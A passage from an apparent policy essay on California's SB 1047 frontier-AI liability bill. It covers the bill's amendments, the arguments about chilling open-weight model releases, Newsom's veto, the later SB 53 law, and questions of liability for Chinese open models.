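| "Reasonable assurance" is too vague | Replaced by "reasonable care" | August |
| The state could fine a developer before any harm | Fines limited to actual harm or an imminent threat | August |
| The new Frontier Model Division would have too much power | Division abolished and its main tasks moved to an existing agency | August |
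| Small fine-tuning projects could bring a developer's duties | $10 million floor added | August |
| Uniform public prices would distort the market | Pricing rule removed | August |

Three broader objections produced no comparable change. OpenAI wanted federal rules, which no amendment to a state bill could provide. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) argued that the bill's fundamental flaw was regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. The open-source groups did not want original developers to be held responsible for what others do with published weights, but the final bill still required developers to take care over such uses before release.

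Many opponents of SB 1047 stayed opposed after it was amended. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), written as the bill headed to the governor, still warned of serious harm to open source. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, law professor Mark Lemley said the changes had helped open-source developers but that compliance would remain a significant burden.

### How liability could stop open releases

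Wiener often answered open-source critics by pointing out that almost none of them would ever train a covered model. Ben Brooks, who was head of public policy at Stability AI (a publisher of open image models), explained in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024) that developers far below the thresholds would still lose out if companies stopped publishing the open models they build on. Researchers, small businesses and hobbyists rely on open models that they could never afford to train, and people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in the previous month.

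A liability bill could deter open-weight releases even if no court ever ruled against a developer. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, lawyers at big companies will advise against a release if one plausible reading of the law makes it very expensive. Meta's lawyers would have had to predict what a jury would think of safeguards that anyone can remove by fine-tuning. The article forecast a market with strong closed models and much weaker open ones.

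The incentives make this prediction plausible. Release A, the beneficial release in the earlier example, would bring its developer $50 million and everyone else $350 million. If 10,000 small companies shared the $350 million equally, each would lose $35,000 when the developer withheld the model. The companies would have no say in the decision, and the developer would have little reason to take a legal risk for them.

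Brooks overstated what the final bill required. He said developers had to guarantee that nobody could misuse a model, even after $10 million of modification, whereas the August amendments required reasonable care. But the argument still holds under the reasonable care standard, because it depends on how uncertain the developer is about how a court would rule.

### Releasing a model and deploying a system

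Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the training method behind modern language models, proposed a way to avoid the problem. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) distinguishes between releasing a model and deploying a system. Releasing a model means giving other people its weights and code, as Meta does on its Llama download page. Deploying a system means running the model as part of an application or online service, such as ChatGPT, where it receives inputs and its outputs affect something.

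Howard would regulate only deployment. A law would cover a system if its models, including fine-tuned or merged versions, took more than a set amount of compute in total to train. It would also cover systems that a company runs internally. A company deploying a system could test how the whole system behaves, monitor its inputs and outputs, and have a person check important decisions. None of these safeguards can be built into model weights that other people will run and modify.

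Howard used Qwen 2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to show how easily people can change models. The original repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and denied that detention camps existed in Xinjiang. Another developer fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version described Taiwan as a sovereign state and discussed the camps in detail. Howard argued that developers could never release a model if they first had to show that no such change could make it dangerous.

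The distinction works well when a company runs the system. If a bank connects an open model to its payment software and the model steals from customers, the bank chose the connections and could have monitored them. The distinction works badly when someone downloads a model to help make a pathogen, because that person is the only deployer and already faces prosecution for murder. Howard conceded that a rule on deployment can only define what is illegal, not physically control what people do.

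Howard also argued that weights cause no harm by themselves because they are only lists of numbers. A written procedure for making nerve gas also causes no harm by itself, but publishing it may still be careless if the author knows that some readers will follow it.

The Qwen example shows that a developer can't control what people do with published weights, which is a reason not to blame the developer for every result. But it also counts against open release and undermines Anthropic's comparison with the laptop, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little good if anyone can cheaply undo that training.

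### When a withheld release is the law working

In response to the fear that SB 1047 would stop model releases, Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stops developers, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". A developer that can't release a model without an unreasonable risk of mass casualties should not release it, and a law that prevents the release is working as intended.

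One journalist thought that requiring developers to certify that their models wouldn't be misused made sense for existential dangers but not for ordinary ones. Terrorists can pack trucks with homemade explosives, for example, but a rule that made manufacturers vouch for every future driver could end truck production, which would be absurd.

Either side can be right, depending on how a release's expected harm compares with its benefits. Once the developer has taken every precaution worth its cost, withholding the release is right if the harm it is still expected to add exceeds its benefit to everyone. If the benefit is larger, a law that causes the developer to withhold the release deters too much. Mowshowitz's reply is therefore correct about release B, which has $600 million of expected harm and $400 million of benefits, but wrong about release A, which has the same benefits and $100 million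 of expected harm.

The harm in this comparison has to be net of any harm the model prevents. If an open model helped criminals do an extra $600 million of damage through cyberattacks, but also helped companies avoid $900 million of damage by finding security flaws, its release would make society $300 million better off even before counting its other uses. One of the attacks might still be large enough to count as a critical harm. Understanding AI doubted in July 2024 that Meta could rely on such benefits in court. The August change to reasonable care made that defense stronger, since negligence law weighs harms against benefits. But the four factors the bill gave courts concerned the developer's protocol and its handling of risk, and none mentioned the benefits of a release.

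A withheld release looks the same from outside whether the law prevented harm or deterred too much, so the developer's reasons matter. If its testers found that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and no existing open model could, the law probably worked. If its lawyers canceled the release before anyone had tested the model, or while equally capable models were free to download, the law probably deterred too much. Liability is supposed to encourage some delays, such as postponing publication for two months to fix a problem.

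### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. Eight members of Congress from California had already asked Newsom for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). In his veto message of September 29, Newsom made two criticisms that seem to conflict. He said the bill left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, according to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*.

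Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom considered the bill too broad, while JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported that he found it both too narrow and too broad.

Newsom objected that small models can be dangerous too, which a wider law could address. But he also complained that the bill did not account for whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. That complaint suggests a law based on how a model is used. Such a law would cover a small model that decides which patients get treatment, but not a large model that drafts emails. This is close to what Howard and NetChoice wanted.

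A law that regulated uses of AI would deal poorly with the disasters that SB 1047 was about. Someone who used a downloaded model to make a weapon at home would be outside regulated settings such as hospitals and banks, and no regulator would know about it. Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that the state could not enforce limits on use against users, let alone against the systems themselves. The complaint about basic functions was also somewhat unfair, because the safety protocol that the bill required for the whole model concerned only critical harms.

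Newsom's later decisions are a better guide to what was acceptable. He asked a group of experts that included Li to recommend guardrails, and said that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", according to Legal Dive. A year later, he signed SB 53, which kept SB 1047's compute threshold and added the revenue test. The new law was neither wider nor based on use, and an efficient open-weight model could fall outside it as easily as outside SB 1047. The main difference was that SB 53 required disclosure and did not impose a general duty of care.

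That difference also reduced the opposition. The California Senate passed its version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### What happened to releases and investment

Opponents predicted that SB 1047 would end open releases and drive companies and investment out of California. Nobody can test these predictions directly, because the bill never took effect. The later laws provide only a weak test, because they create no new liability for disasters and only California's was in force during 2026.

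Developers continued to release open models. In January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, the American company Arcee AI released its open-weight model Trinity Large. Chinese developers followed with DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. But all of these models appear to have been trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so SB 53 imposed no duties on their developers and gave them no reason to stop.

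These releases do weaken one part of the chilling-effect argument. Brooks and others assumed that developers building on open models would need ones above the threshold to keep up. By 2026, models trained with much less compute were only months behind the best closed ones. Even if SB 1047 had stopped every open release above its thresholds, small companies would still have had strong models to build on.

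Investment did not collapse. San Francisco-based Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. This is weak evidence about open-source companies, and it doesn't show how much investors would have put in without the law.

Liability law doesn't explain the timing of Meta's turn toward closed models well, although opponents had predicted such an outcome. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". California had no comparable liability law by then, and Newsom did not sign SB 53 until two months later. But New York's legislature had passed the stricter first version of the RAISE Act in June, so worry about future liability could have played some part.

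Other explanations are at least as plausible. In 2024, Zuckerberg justified free releases partly by citing the billions of dollars Meta saved when other companies adopted and improved its data center designs. That reasoning weakens as models become more expensive and competitors gain more from them. DeepSeek, for example, used Llama models in its distillation experiments. Before the veto, the newsletter Understanding AI had suggested that training might become too expensive even for Zuckerberg to give models away. The 2025 essay itself cited new safety concerns.

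Opponents also pointed to companies that had already withheld products for legal reasons. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Meta and Apple had kept some AI models and features out of the European Union. Representative Zoe Lofgren also cited Meta's decision in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). But Meta's dispute was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training, and Apple's was about competition law. The examples show that legal uncertainty can keep products off a market, but neither involved liability for misuse.

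Leaving California would also have done less to free developers from the bill than opponents suggested. Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument" because the rules would still have applied to companies that offer their services to Californians. A company with a closed model could have blocked users in the state, but an open-weight developer that excluded them in its license could not have stopped them from getting a copy.

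### Chinese models and the reach of American liability

In June 2024, Howard said that two of the three strongest open models were Chinese and warned that restricting Californian developers would make Americans depend on Chinese software. Much of that dependence has developed without SB 1047. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to customize and good. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, in The Record, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as the report's examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and wanted the government to build up American open models.

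A law that made only American developers pay for misuse would work against that last aim. An American court can in principle apply the same tort rules to a Chinese lab, but it first needs authority over the lab. In a 2011 case, *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro*, the US Supreme Court held that a man injured in New Jersey could not sue an English manufacturer there, although the company had sold its machines through an American distributor. A lab that merely posts weights on the internet could make a similar argument. Even if the victim won, Chinese courts might refuse to enforce the judgment. A company like Alibaba, which does business in the United States, is easier to reach than a lab with no American assets.

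American companies that run these models can still be held liable. A business that builds a customer service agent on Kimi K3 owes ordinary care to the people it foreseeably puts at risk, so it has a reason to test the model and limit what the agent can do. But the business did not choose the training data and usually knows less about the model's dangers than the lab that made it. Neither the business nor the lab is likely to pay damages if a criminal downloads the model and runs it at home.

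Developers often argue that holding back an American model achieves nothing if a Chinese lab will soon publish an equivalent. Suppose release B would stay useful for two years, with its benefits and harms spread evenly over that time, and a Chinese lab publishes an equally capable model four months after B would have come out. Withholding B then prevents only the first four months of benefits and harms, or one sixth of the total. It avoids $100 million of expected harm and costs $67 million in benefits, so society gains $33 million instead of the $200 million it would gain without the Chinese release.

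By the same arithmetic, if liability wrongly stops release A, it costs society about $50 million over the four months instead of $300 million. Foreign competition therefore makes liability less useful against dangerous releases and a chilling effect less costly, but release B is still a bad idea. The calculation leaves out the security risk of relying on Chinese models, which would make mistakes about American releases more costly.

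Rules for companies that supply computing power could cover foreign models that rules for developers don't. SB 1047's customer-check and shutdown requirements for operators of large computing clusters would have applied regardless of where a model came from, but not to smaller customers or people running models on their own machines.
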